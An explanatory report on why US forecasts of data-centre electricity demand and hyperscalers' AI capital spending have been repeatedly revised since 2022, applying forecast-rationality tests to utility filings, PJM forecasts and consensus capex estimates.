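# Why energy and capital-spending forecasts for AI keep being revised, and what AI forecasters can learn from it

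## What a forecast revision is and when it shows bias

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of servers that draw electricity day and night. Growing use of AI has led technology companies to multiply their spending on chips and buildings, and US utilities now expect data centres to cause more of the growth in electricity demand than any other kind of customer. Since 2022, forecasters have repeatedly revised their estimates of both electricity demand and spending, often by large factors. Large revisions alone do not show poor forecasting, because forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something new. Economists have statistical tests that help separate this kind of learning from bias.

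### Who forecasts what

Electric utilities and grid operators forecast demand in the areas they serve. Their central figure is peak load, the highest demand at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires every utility whose planning area peaks above 200 megawatts (0.2 GW) to file its forecasts each year, under the instructions to *Form 714* (2020). The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up these filings. Its report *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2025 filings forecast 166 GW of growth in summer peak load over five years, about 55% of it from data centres. Some grid operators also publish their own forecasts. For example, PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) gives a 20-year outlook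 for all or part of 13 eastern states.

Planners use these figures to decide which power plants and transmission lines to build, and in some regions to decide how much generating capacity to buy in advance at auction. They cannot wait for the demand to appear, because a large data centre can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission usually take three to seven years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Utilities therefore rely on interconnection requests, which are customers' applications to connect to the grid, and must guess the realization rate, the share of requested capacity that connects by the planned date.

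Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and forecasts of it are in dollars. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, publish their own forecasts, called guidance. Meta, for example, raised its 2026 guidance from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Financial analysts publish separate estimates, and the average or median of these is the consensus estimate. After third-quarter earnings in 2025, the consensus for the hyperscalers' 2026 capex was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs. Investors, lenders and credit-rating agencies act on such numbers. S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 partly because of its surging capex (FactSet, 2026).

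Consultancies, research institutes and government bodies forecast how much electricity data centres will use over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). Planners and regulators can compare these projections with the utilities' own numbers, but the projections disagree widely. The projections that Xie and colleagues collected for US data centres in 2030 span several hundred TWh.

To convert gigawatts of peak demand into terawatt-hours of energy use, a forecaster needs a load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. Wilson and colleagues put the load factor of the whole US system at about 60% and cite 82% for large data centres in Dominion's Virginia territory. At 82%, ten gigawatts of data centres would use about 72 TWh a year. At 100%, which some utilities may be assuming but Wilson and colleagues call unrealistic, they would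 use about 88 TWh. Changing only this assumption from 82% to 100% would raise the energy forecast by more than a fifth.

### Vintages, fixed targets and moving windows

A forecast vintage is the forecast as it stood on a given publication date. Catalyst Cooperative's *core_ferc714__yearly_planning_area_demand_forecast*, a cleaned version of the Form 714 filings, has a row for each combination of utility, report year and forecast year. The rows for one utility and one forecast year make up a fixed-target forecast, which is a series of forecasts for the same date. A revision is the change from one forecast in the series to the next. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low.

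Revisions can go either way. In January 2026 PJM forecast a lower peak for summer 2026 than it had a year earlier. The American Public Power Association (2026) puts the contributions to this change at 0.7% from large loads (single very large customers, such as data centres), 0.5% from the economic outlook and 0.1% from electric vehicles. In 2024 the consultancy McKinsey published three versions of its forecast of US data-centre capacity through 2030, in March, September and December, and the forecast rose over the year.

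A rolling forecast covers a window that moves with the calendar, such as growth over the next five years. In the best-known US series, which is of this type, Wilson and colleagues report five-year growth forecasts of 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. These differences combine revisions with the movement of the window. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected demand to grow by 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 GW in the years 2023 to 2027 and by 18 GW in 2028. The five-year figure would be 24 GW in 2022 and 40 GW in 2023, even though the forecaster had not changed the number for any year. The two effects can be separated only by comparing forecasts made at different times for the same calendar year.

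### Why a good forecast still changes

A forecaster writing in 2021 could not have known that ChatGPT would appear in November 2022, or how many people would use it, but should have revised a 2030 forecast afterward. A revision shows bias only if somebody could have predicted it.

Let X be an outcome fixed in advance, such as peak load in 2030. Let F(t) be the forecast made at time t, and R(t) = F(t) − F(t−1) the revision. If F(t) is the average outcome to expect given everything known at time t, then

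E[ R(t) | R(t−1) ] = 0

If a forecast uses everything the forecaster knows, the expected value of the next revision, given the last one, is zero. At time t−1 the forecaster knows R(t−1). If a rise of that size implied that the next revision would be +5 GW on average, then the best estimate at t−1 was already 5 GW above F(t−1), and the forecaster had left out information they already had. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, state this as a requirement that successive adjustments to a forecast of one event fluctuate randomly. The rule also applies to a probability that a forecaster updates over time.

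The condition doesn't limit the size of revisions, and even an excellent forecast of something volatile will change a lot. It also applies only to forecasts of the average outcome. A company that gives guidance it is sure to meet, or a utility that files a high number to be safe, isn't forecasting the average, and its revisions may drift predictably for that reason alone.

### Testing revisions against earlier revisions

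The economist William Nordhaus turned the condition into a test. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it, and weakly efficient if it at least contains the information in past forecasts. The test is a regression, a fitted straight line, of each revision on the one before:

R(t) = α + λ R(t−1) + u(t)

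Here u(t) is the part the line does not explain, α is the average drift, and λ measures how far one revision carries over into the next. Weak efficiency requires both α and λ to be zero. A positive λ means forecasters move in the right direction but too little at a time. One cause is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a starting figure when new evidence arrives. A negative λ means they overshoot and then reverse part of the change.

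The invented figures below show two forecasters who each publish six vintages of peak load in 2030, in gigawatts.

| Vintage | Prompt forecaster | Revision | Gradual forecaster | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 106 | +6 | 116 | +16 |
| 3 | 112 | +6 | 124 | +8 |
| 4 | 106 | −6 | 128 | +4 |
| 5 | 100 | −6 | 130 | +2 |
| 6 | 106 | +6 | 131 | +1 |

For the prompt forecaster, a rise is followed once by a rise and once by a fall, and so is a fall. Knowing the last revision therefore doesn't help predict the next, and the regression gives λ = 0 and α = 0. The gradual forecaster's revisions halve each time, so λ = 0.5. By vintage 3, a reader who noticed this pattern could have predicted the next revision of +4, and could have added all the remaining revisions (4 + 2 + 1 and so on) to the forecast to reach 132 at once.

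λ alone is not enough to detect bias. If a forecaster adds exactly 5 GW at every vintage, the revisions never vary, so there is no slope to estimate, and the bias appears only in the average revision.

Forecasters' revisions are often positively correlated, a sign of bias. Nordhaus found this in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, applied the regression to about 189,000 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. For three-month revisions of consensus forecasts, λ was about 0.5.

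### Testing errors against revisions

A related test uses outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed the forecast error on the latest revision:

X − F(t) = α + β [F(t) − F(t−1)] + ε(t)

where ε(t) is again the unexplained part. If β is positive, outcomes tend to land above forecasts that have just risen, so the rise was too small. Suppose the gradual forecaster's outcome turns out to be 132. The errors from vintage 2 onward are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the same as the revisions, and β = 1.

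The two slopes are connected. Suppose each new forecast gives weight λ to the old forecast and 1 − λ to the best estimate that current evidence supports. The remaining gap between the new forecast and that best estimate is then λ/(1 − λ) times the revision just made, so β = λ/(1 − λ). In the 2010 working-paper version of their study, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. When the consensus rose by one percentage point, inflation came in on average 1.23 points above the new forecast. The implied λ is about 0.55, so more than half the weight stayed on the old forecast.

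The difference in data needs is decisive for AI because nobody can compute the errors of forecasts for 2030 until that year is over, but revisions to those forecasts already exist. Dovern and colleagues prefer the Nordhaus regression for a similar reason, because they don't have to choose which corrected version of the official statistics to treat as the outcome.

Neither slope shows who is at fault. Suppose each analyst sees slightly different, unreliable evidence and sensibly gives it only part weight. Averaging the forecasts cancels the errors in the evidence but not the caution, so the consensus under-reacts even though every analyst behaved well. Dovern and colleagues found slopes about half as large for individual forecasters as for averages (0.20 against 0.40 in their main specification). In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found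 that individuals typically over-react while the consensus under-reacts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also show that forecasters who know the right number but dislike changing their forecasts in front of clients would produce the same positive slope.

### Where the tests break down

AI forecasts have few vintages. If the true λ is zero, an estimate from n pairs of revisions is typically off by about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for the four pairs in the table. Telling a λ of 0.4 from zero takes roughly 25 pairs, or about 25 years of annual forecasts of the same year. The error regression is also unreliable in short series. If the prompt forecaster's outcome is 106, it gives a β of about −0.4, which suggests over-reaction even though the revisions show no such pattern. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts of several events to make the test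 more powerful. Successive consensus estimates of hyperscaler capex could be pooled this way, with one series for each year of spending.

Definitions also change between vintages. FactSet puts 2026 capex for five hyperscalers at more than $690 billion, counting cash spending in each company's fiscal year. Company guidance for calendar 2026, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, totals nearly $800 billion. A reader who compares an early forecast using one definition with a later forecast using the other will see a revision of over $100 billion that no forecaster made. Changes in method can also produce revisions. PJM attributed part of its 2026 reduction to better vetting of large-load requests, which corrects its procedure more than it reflects news about demand.

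The arrival of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and code, hit every utility and every analyst at once. Forty utilities that all raised their forecasts in the same year therefore provide something much closer to one observation than to forty. A shared shock can also distort estimates. Dovern and colleagues left out growth forecasts made in December 2008, in the aftermath of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, because including them pushed one estimate of λ above 1, which none of the theories allows.

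Even an efficient forecaster should sometimes expect a run of upward revisions. Suppose a 2030 forecast accounts for a 10% chance, before each new vintage, of news of an AI bust that would cut it by 36 GW, and a 90% chance of news that would raise it by 4 GW. The expected revision is zero, but four increases in a row will happen about two times in three, and an observer who has not yet seen a bust will suspect bias. Dovern and colleagues found a milder form of this skew in growth forecasts, where downward revisions were rarer than upward ones but larger.

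Forecasters can also be slow to learn how a quantity behaves. Both tests assume that they already know this and lack only the latest data. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, instead simulated forecasters who update their beliefs by the rules of probability but must work out from the data how persistent changes in interest rates are. Starting from reasonable beliefs in 1951, these forecasters still failed the standard tests decades later, much as real ones did. In further simulations, forecasters who began by expecting changes to fade too quickly under-reacted, and those who began by expecting them to last too long over-reacted. A utility planner who had seen twenty years of nearly flat demand before 2022 was in a similar position to the forecasters who under-reacted.

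Forecasters learn faster from news that is easy to see. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sluggishness in forecasts just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone saw on the day. Planners learned about AI's effect on power demand piecemeal, through connection requests, chip orders and quarterly earnings calls. With so few vintages, a positive slope in an AI series is a reason to check whether forecasters used the information they had at each date, such as published guidance or reasons to doubt some connection requests.

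## How US electricity demand forecasts are made and how they have changed since 2022

Forecasters make judgements at every step between a customer's request for power and the national totals that Grid Strategies compiles. Changing any of those judgements can raise or lower the totals.

### From a customer's request to a national total

Forecasters begin with ordinary demand from homes, shops, offices and most factories. As a group, these customers behave fairly predictably, so past data are a good guide to their future demand. PJM (2026) fitted separate models for residential, commercial and industrial customers to data from 2015 to 2024. To project demand, it used an economic forecast from Moody's Analytics, data on household appliances and their efficiency, and S&P Global's forecasts of rooftop solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. Because peak demand depends on the weather, PJM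 also ran its models through 403 scenarios based on weather from 1994 to 2024. The forecast peak is therefore the peak expected in typical weather, and demand in a very hot summer can exceed it.

This method fails for data centres. The American Public Power Association explains that utilities often know about large projects that PJM is unaware of and that its statistical models may miss. Utilities therefore ask PJM to add these projects by hand, as large-load adjustments. Individual projects are big enough to matter. Wilson and colleagues report that the average proposed US data centre grew from 150 megawatts (MW) in 2023 to 300 MW in 2024.

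Planners can count the same growth twice when they add projects by hand. Suppose that ordinary demand in an area is flat at 1,000 MW, and that data centres there grew from nothing to 100 MW over the past five years. A trend line fitted to total demand would rise from 1,100 MW now to 1,200 MW in five years. If the planner then added 300 MW of new data centres, the forecast would be 1,500 MW. It should be 1,400 MW, made up of 1,000 MW of ordinary demand, 100 MW of existing data centres and 300 MW of new ones. According to slides from February 2026, PJM avoids this by subtracting data centres from the historical record, projecting the remainder, and then adding the full data-centre forecast (PJM, 2026). Some double counting can remain, because an economic forecast may already include growth that data centres cause. PJM (2026) listed a review of its economic data for double counting among its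 forecasting work that July.

The planner must also decide how much of each request to count. Wilson and colleagues list five things to estimate: whether the customer will complete the project, how much of the requested power it will use, when it will start, how fast it will ramp up, and its load factor. Leaving the load factor aside, because it affects energy use more than peak load, the calculation for one project is roughly

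expected load in year t = requested capacity × chance of completion × share of capacity used × share of that load reached by year t

For a 300 MW request, a planner who assumes 60%, 70% and 50% for the three fractions gets 63 MW, while one who assumes 80%, 90% and 75% gets 162 MW. Utilities often set these fractions by professional judgement and have few alternatives, because many of the new facilities have no historical data. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) describes this lack of data as a novel challenge for forecasters.

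Wilson (2026), in *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts*, told state energy officials that utilities' large-load forecasts almost never equal the total of the requests they receive, though some smaller utilities may be exceptions. Georgia Power, for example, allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, abandon the project or use less power than announced. But most methods for making these adjustments are only a few years old, and Wilson said that the data customers supply early in the process are unreliable in some respects.

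In regions with a grid operator, utilities send their adjustments to the operator for review. PJM has no queue of its own for large loads and depends on what the utilities submit. It asks for submissions in July, receives them in early September, presents preliminary decisions in October or November and publishes the forecast in January (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). News that arrives in the autumn may therefore have to wait for the following year's forecast.

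Planning areas report their forecasts to FERC on Form 714. Wilson and colleagues found numerous errors in these filings, such as figures in the wrong units, and FERC does not appear to check them. Some planning areas also lie inside others, so adding up all the filings would count some customers twice. FERC publishes no official total, so Grid Strategies uses its staff's judgement to remove these overlaps. It also includes forecasts that planners have published since filing.

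### Growth rose nearly sevenfold, the peak by a sixth

Grid Strategies has published its totals since December 2023. The table shows what each year's filings implied for summer peak load, in gigawatts.

| Filing year | Growth, 2025 to 2030 | Peak in 2030 | Revision to the 2030 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 846 | |
| 2023 | 38 | 867 | +20 |
| 2024 | 64 | 893 | +26 |
| 2025 | 150 | 980 | +87 |
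| 2025, with a later update | 166 | 995 | +103 |

The update in the last row is a 16 GW increase from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States.

Grid Strategies' headline forecast covers a later period each year, but in the 2025 report Wilson and colleagues compared all four years' forecasts over the same period, 2025 to 2030. The 24 GW is the difference between the peaks of 822 GW in 2025 and 846 GW in 2030 that utilities forecast in 2022. Differences among the four numbers are therefore revisions.

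The headline forecasts followed a different pattern when first published. The 2023 figure was 38 GW of growth through 2028, which Wilson remembers thinking was "huge", according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. The forecast growth in the next report was 128 GW, to a peak of 947 GW in 2029, according to RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*. The 2025 figure was 166 GW.

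The 2024 filings showed 66 GW of growth from 2024 to 2029, and newer forecasts that planners published after filing added 61 GW, for a total of 128 GW after allowing for rounding. The five-year growth forecast in 2025 was about two and a half times the growth in the 2024 filings, but about 30% higher than the updated 2024 total. Neither comparison is quite like for like, because the 2025 total includes only one update, and Wilson and colleagues expected more updates.

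The filings therefore make the jump in 2025 look more sudden than it was. The clearest case is ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, whose forecast for 2030 was 90.3 GW in both the 2023 and 2024 filings, then 138.9 GW in 2025. That increase accounts for more than half of the national revision between the 2024 and 2025 filings. The identical figures suggest that ERCOT carried the older number over in 2024. Running Nordhaus's regression on the filings would therefore measure delays in reporting new forecasts as well as delays in forecasters changing their minds.

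Growth is also a misleading measure of how wrong the earlier forecasts were, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. From the 2022 filings to the 2025 filings, the forecast of the 2030 peak rose by about 16%, or 18% with the SPP update. With the update, the increase was 149 GW, of which 142 GW was extra growth after 2025 and 7 GW was a higher starting point. The extra 142 GW is a moderate correction to the earlier peak forecast of 846 GW, but it raised forecast growth nearly sevenfold from 24 GW.

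The level is useful for judging whether the existing system is about the right size. The growth figure is more relevant to deciding how many power plants to build, although old plants also need replacing.

The revision also varied by region. ERCOT, PJM, SPP, Georgia Power and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, account for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the 2030 forecast since 2022. Florida Power & Light's forecast fell from 30.4 to 27.9 GW.

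### Whether the 2025 forecasts are too high

Wilson and colleagues attribute about 90 GW of the 166 GW to data centres. Utilities do not report data-centre demand in a standard way, so the team read the forecast documents for areas that make up about 90% of national load and inferred the data-centre share where necessary. They concluded that the 90 GW was probably about 25 GW too high.

They reached that figure by comparing the utilities' 90 GW forecast with estimates made by other methods. In May 2024 the investment bank TD Cowen had used expected shipments of data-centre chips to project that data centres would need 65 GW of new power by 2030. Cleanview, a company that tracks individual projects, listed about 60 GW due to begin operating before 2030. Several other analysts' forecasts were also well below 90 GW. If data centres need at most 65 GW, the utilities' forecast is 25 GW too high,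 which is 28% of their figure or about 40% of the 65 GW benchmark. Removing that excess would lower total five-year growth to 141 GW.

The 25 GW is a gap between forecasts, and the benchmarks have weaknesses too. TD Cowen's projection was more than a year old when utilities filed in 2025, and technology companies had since raised their spending plans. Cleanview may not track every project, which would make its total too low. But Wilson and colleagues did not reduce that total for facilities still ramping up in 2030, which would make it too high as a measure of load. Some analysts also use data that utilities publish, so their forecasts are not fully independent of the utilities' own. Utilities' forecasts have omissions as well. PacifiCorp, which serves parts of the West, leaves out new data centres because it expects them to supply their own power.

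Forecasts of total electricity use give another reason to doubt the utilities' 2025 filings, which implied that use would grow by 5.7% a year until 2030. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). If the EIA is right, use would have to grow by about 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total. US electricity use last grew that fast in the 1950s, when growth averaged 8.5% a year.

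This comparison is stronger evidence against the energy forecasts than against the peak forecasts. The new demand in the filings implies a load factor of 96%, which suggests that some utilities assumed unrealistically high load factors for data centres.

### Whether the 2022 forecasts were too low

Wilson and colleagues also looked back at the 2022 filings, whose forecast utilities later revised up rather than down. Utilities had expected the peak to rise by 18 GW, from 804 GW in 2022 to 822 GW in 2025. The 2025 filings put the 2025 peak at 829 GW, a rise of 25 GW, which is more than a third larger than forecast.

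Wilson and colleagues call the 25 GW "actual" growth, but the 829 GW is the forecast for 2025 that utilities filed that year, not a metered peak. The look-back therefore measures a 7 GW revision, and the forecast error could be larger or smaller. A forecast filed in the same year should be close to the metered peak, because planners already know which customers have connected, but it still assumes typical weather.

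The metered peak alone can't show whether a forecast was accurate, because weather can move a single summer's peak by several per cent. Three US grid operators set peak-load records in the summer of 2026, which Industrial Info Resources' *All-Time Hot Summer Causes Three RTOs to Set Peak Hourly Load Records* attributes to the heat. A fair comparison would first adjust the metered peak to typical weather. For large loads, a more direct check is to compare each utility's forecast adjustments with the power those customers drew. Utilities now give PJM this kind of data, and PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) uses it to compare forecast large loads with peaks in the summer of 2025.

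Utilities' 2022 forecasts for 2025 were too low, but their 2025 forecasts for 2030 could still be too high. They made the 2022 forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, after two decades in which demand had grown by less than 1% a year. In 2025 they were adding tens of gigawatts to their forecasts because of customers' requests. The 7 GW miss is also less than 1% of the national peak, and the 2022 forecasts covered only three years, with many of the relevant projects already under way when utilities made them. The miss is therefore weak evidence of how well utilities can forecast a data-centre boom five years ahead.

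### Forecasts that planners have lowered

Not all revisions since 2022 have been upward. New England's grid operator, ISO New England, forecast a 2030 winter peak of 25.2 GW in the 2022 filings and 26.6 GW in 2023, then cut it to 25.8 GW in 2024 and 22.3 GW in 2025, 16% below the 2023 figure. The region has little data-centre activity, and its winter peak depends more on how many households switch to electric vehicles and heat pumps. ISO New England lowered its expectations for both. Before the AI boom, planners expected these technologies to drive demand growth. The fall in their expected contribution is not visible in the national total because a larger rise in expected demand from data centres offsets it.

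PJM is a more important case because data centres drive most of its growth. Its forecast for the 2030 summer peak rose every year, from 153.8 GW in the 2022 filing to 157.9, 167.9 and then 183.9 GW in 2025. In September 2025, its utilities submitted requests that could have added up to 27 GW to the next forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's consumer advocate, objected that the requests were far above earlier ones and that acting on them would cost customers billions of dollars. Wilson and colleagues expected PJM to raise its forecast again.

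In January 2026 PJM instead lowered its forecast for every year through 2032, including cuts of 2.6 GW for 2026, 4.4 GW for 2028 and 1.6 GW for 2031. It had lowered its economic and electric-vehicle forecasts and changed how it treated uncertain projects. For the near-term years it counted only "firm" projects, meaning those with a commitment such as an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. For later years it also included "non-firm" projects, but reduced their projected demand to reflect their lower chance of completion. In a letter the month before, PJM's board (2025) had described this as sorting projects by certainty and giving each category a different probability.

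PJM's long-term forecast rose under the stricter rule, whereas a general loss of confidence in data centres would have lowered it. In the 2025 forecast, the summer peak climbed to about 220 GW over 15 years, according to *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report. In the 2026 forecast, it reaches 222 GW in 2036, about four years sooner. PJM's record summer peak as of 2025 was 165 GW, set in 2006.

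After three increases in a row, a forecaster who always adjusts too little would have raised the near-term forecast again. PJM's cut is only weak evidence against that pattern, because much of the cut came from a new rule. If the old rule counted projects that had no contract, its forecasts were probably too high, and the cut corrects a bias that PJM could have known about at the time, because the information about which customers had signed contracts already existed.

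PJM has tightened the process further for its 2027 forecast. PJM (2026) announced in September that utilities must now report the status of each contract, ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and give state regulators a chance to comment. Twelve utilities presented requests that month. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to forecast data-centre demand independently, for the first time. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead that project, start from an unconstrained estimate of demand and then apply constraints, which for PJM include shortages of power and materials. They also build a separate bottom-up forecast and reconcile it with the first. If the two differ widely, PJM will have an estimate of uncertainty that it could not get from utilities' requests alone.

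Early signs point to another cut in the near term. Utilities in PJM's territory had lowered their large-load forecasts by early November 2026, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, as a result, PJM's planned "backstop" procurement, an extra purchase of power supply to serve data centres, could shrink from 6.8 GW to as little as 0.63 GW. That reduction of about 6.2 GW would be only 4% of the summer peak PJM had forecast for 2026, but more than nine-tenths of the planned purchase. PJM will publish the 2027 forecast in January 2027.

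## How analysts' estimates of technology companies' capital spending have changed

Forecasts of capital spending are easier to check than forecasts of peak load in 2030, because analysts mostly look one or two years ahead and companies report their spending every quarter. In 2024, 2025 and 2026, analysts' estimates at the start of the year were far too low.

### How a consensus estimate forms

Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each company's revenue, costs and capex quarter by quarter. Companies report results in "earnings seasons" that begin in January, April, July and October, and many give guidance on a call with analysts the same day. The analysts then update their forecasts, and data companies such as Bloomberg and Visible Alpha combine these into a consensus for each company. Adding up the consensus for each hyperscaler gives one for the group.

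On a call in April 2026, Microsoft forecast capital spending of roughly $190 billion for the calendar year. Before the call, analysts had expected $154.6 billion. Microsoft had spent $31.9 billion from January to March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and forecast over $40 billion for April to June. That leaves about $118 billion for the second half of the year, and a UBS analyst asked on the call whether Microsoft could really spend "$120 billion" in that time.

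Companies rarely give a dollar figure for the following year's capital spending. In October 2026 they described their 2027 plans only in phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more", which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. Analysts must therefore rely on their own assumptions for most of the preceding year, and may have to revise their estimates sharply when the first dollar figures arrive. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta announced how much they planned to spend that year. *Tech* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), a note from the research firm CreditSights, reported that all three figures exceeded the firm's own estimates, which were already well above consensus. CreditSights raised its forecast for five companies from about $620 billion in January to about $750 billion in February.

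Companies also sometimes spend more or less than their own guidance. Microsoft expected to spend $30 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later it expected to spend over $50 billion but spent $45.2 billion.

### Forecasts of spending from 2024 to 2027

The table gives successive consensus estimates in billions of dollars, with outcomes for the two years that are complete.

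| Year of spending | Date of estimate | Amount | Growth on previous year | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 2024 | about 185 | about 20% | US hyperscalers |
| 2024 | Outcome | 241 | 56% | US hyperscalers |
| 2025 | January 2025 | about 289 | about 20% | US hyperscalers |
| 2025 | Outcome | 416 | 73% | US hyperscalers |
| 2026 | October 2025 | 465 | 13% | US hyperscalers |
| 2026 | December 2025 | 527 | 28% | US hyperscalers |
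| 2026 | January 2026 | 540 | 31% | US hyperscalers |
| 2026 | February 2026 | 667 | 62% | US hyperscalers |
| 2026 | June 2026 | about 754 | 84% | US hyperscalers |
| 2026 | August 2026 | 794 | 93% | US hyperscalers |
| 2027 | June 2026 | 920 | 22% | US hyperscalers |
| 2027 | September 2026 | about 1,100 | about 39% | Five US hyperscalers |
| 2027 | November 2026 | 1,040 | about 42% | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta |

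Most of the estimates come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Its *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gives the first two for 2026, and its *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the August one. *AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026) reports that the bank's figure rose by $127 billion during one earnings season to $667 billion in February. *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) gives the June figures for 2027, from which the June figure for 2026 follows. *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the September figure. *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) gives the November one, which is from the investment bank Jefferies.

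The outcomes come from a chart by the fund manager Vanguard. Goldman Sachs gives only growth rates for the estimates of January 2024 and January 2025, so the dollar amounts in those rows are Vanguard's totals for the previous year plus 20%. The growth rates for 2026 are calculated from 2025 spending of $412 billion, the amount implied by Goldman Sachs's 62% growth estimate.

Goldman Sachs's published summaries do not list the companies in most of these totals or explain how the bank treats fiscal years. The companies are probably Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the five that most analysts count. Fiscal years matter because Microsoft's ends in June. *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (Buchbinder, 2026) used Bloomberg's median estimates for each company's own fiscal year, which put Microsoft's 2026 capex at around $105 billion, compared with the $154.6 billion that analysts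 expected for the calendar year.

Totals also differ between providers. In April 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) reported a Visible Alpha consensus of $622 billion for 2026, $45 billion below Goldman Sachs's February figure. The gap was larger in June, when 龙 cited both the $920 billion consensus for 2027 and a Morgan Stanley total of more than $1.1 trillion.

### The slowdown that analysts kept predicting

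At the start of 2024 and again at the start of 2025, analysts expected technology companies' capital spending to grow by roughly 20%, but Goldman Sachs found that it grew by more than 50% in both years. In late 2025 spending was growing at 75% a year. Analysts expected that rate to drop to 49% in the fourth quarter and to 25% by the end of 2026.

Goldman Sachs gains when investors expect spending to keep rising, because it helps technology companies sell shares and bonds and earns money from investors who trade them. Vanguard's totals support Goldman Sachs's account of the outcomes, but Goldman Sachs is the only source for the 20% estimates. Its own forecasts were also too low. In December 2025 it said spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion, and in February 2026 its optimistic case was $700–725 billion. By August the consensus was $794 billion.

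There was no sign of the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. The companies' full-year guidance changed as follows, in billions of dollars. Microsoft gave no calendar-year figure in January, so that entry is Fitzgerald's estimate.

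| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the October earnings season, the top of the combined range fell for the first time that year without a change in accounting. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, some of which it expects in the first half of 2027. Such a delay moves spending from one year's forecast to the next without changing how much the company plans to buy.

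Analysts have also sometimes overestimated Microsoft's capital spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter spending was below analysts' predictions, and SiliconANGLE reports the same for the first quarter. Analysts overestimated how quickly Microsoft could take delivery in those quarters, even though in April they had underestimated its spending for the whole year.

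Analysts now expect the slowdown later than they did before. In June 2026 they expected growth to fall from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027, but by September the 2027 estimate implied growth of about 39%. Vanguard's chart shows a consensus of about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Analysts therefore now expect growth nearly to stop in 2028.

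Growth must slow eventually. If spending grew by 70% a year from $794 billion, it would reach $3.9 trillion in 2029, about 12% of the US economy at its present size. Analysts were therefore right to expect a slowdown, but three years in a row they predicted it too soon. Anchoring partly explains why they kept expecting growth to fade.

### Applying the revision tests

The 2026 estimates in the table are close to a fixed-target forecast, because one bank compiled them all for the same year of spending. Using one estimate per earnings season ($465, $540, $667, $754 and $794 billion) gives four upward revisions of $75, $127, $87 and $40 billion. Nordhaus's regression on the three pairs of successive revisions gives a slope λ of about −0.3 and an intercept α of about $110 billion.

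The slope is not informative, because an estimate of λ from three pairs is typically off by about 0.6, so neither under-reaction nor over-reaction is ruled out. The four revisions were all upward and averaged $82 billion. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, four rises in a row would happen one time in 16. The run would be less surprising if analysts were allowing for a small chance of an AI bust.

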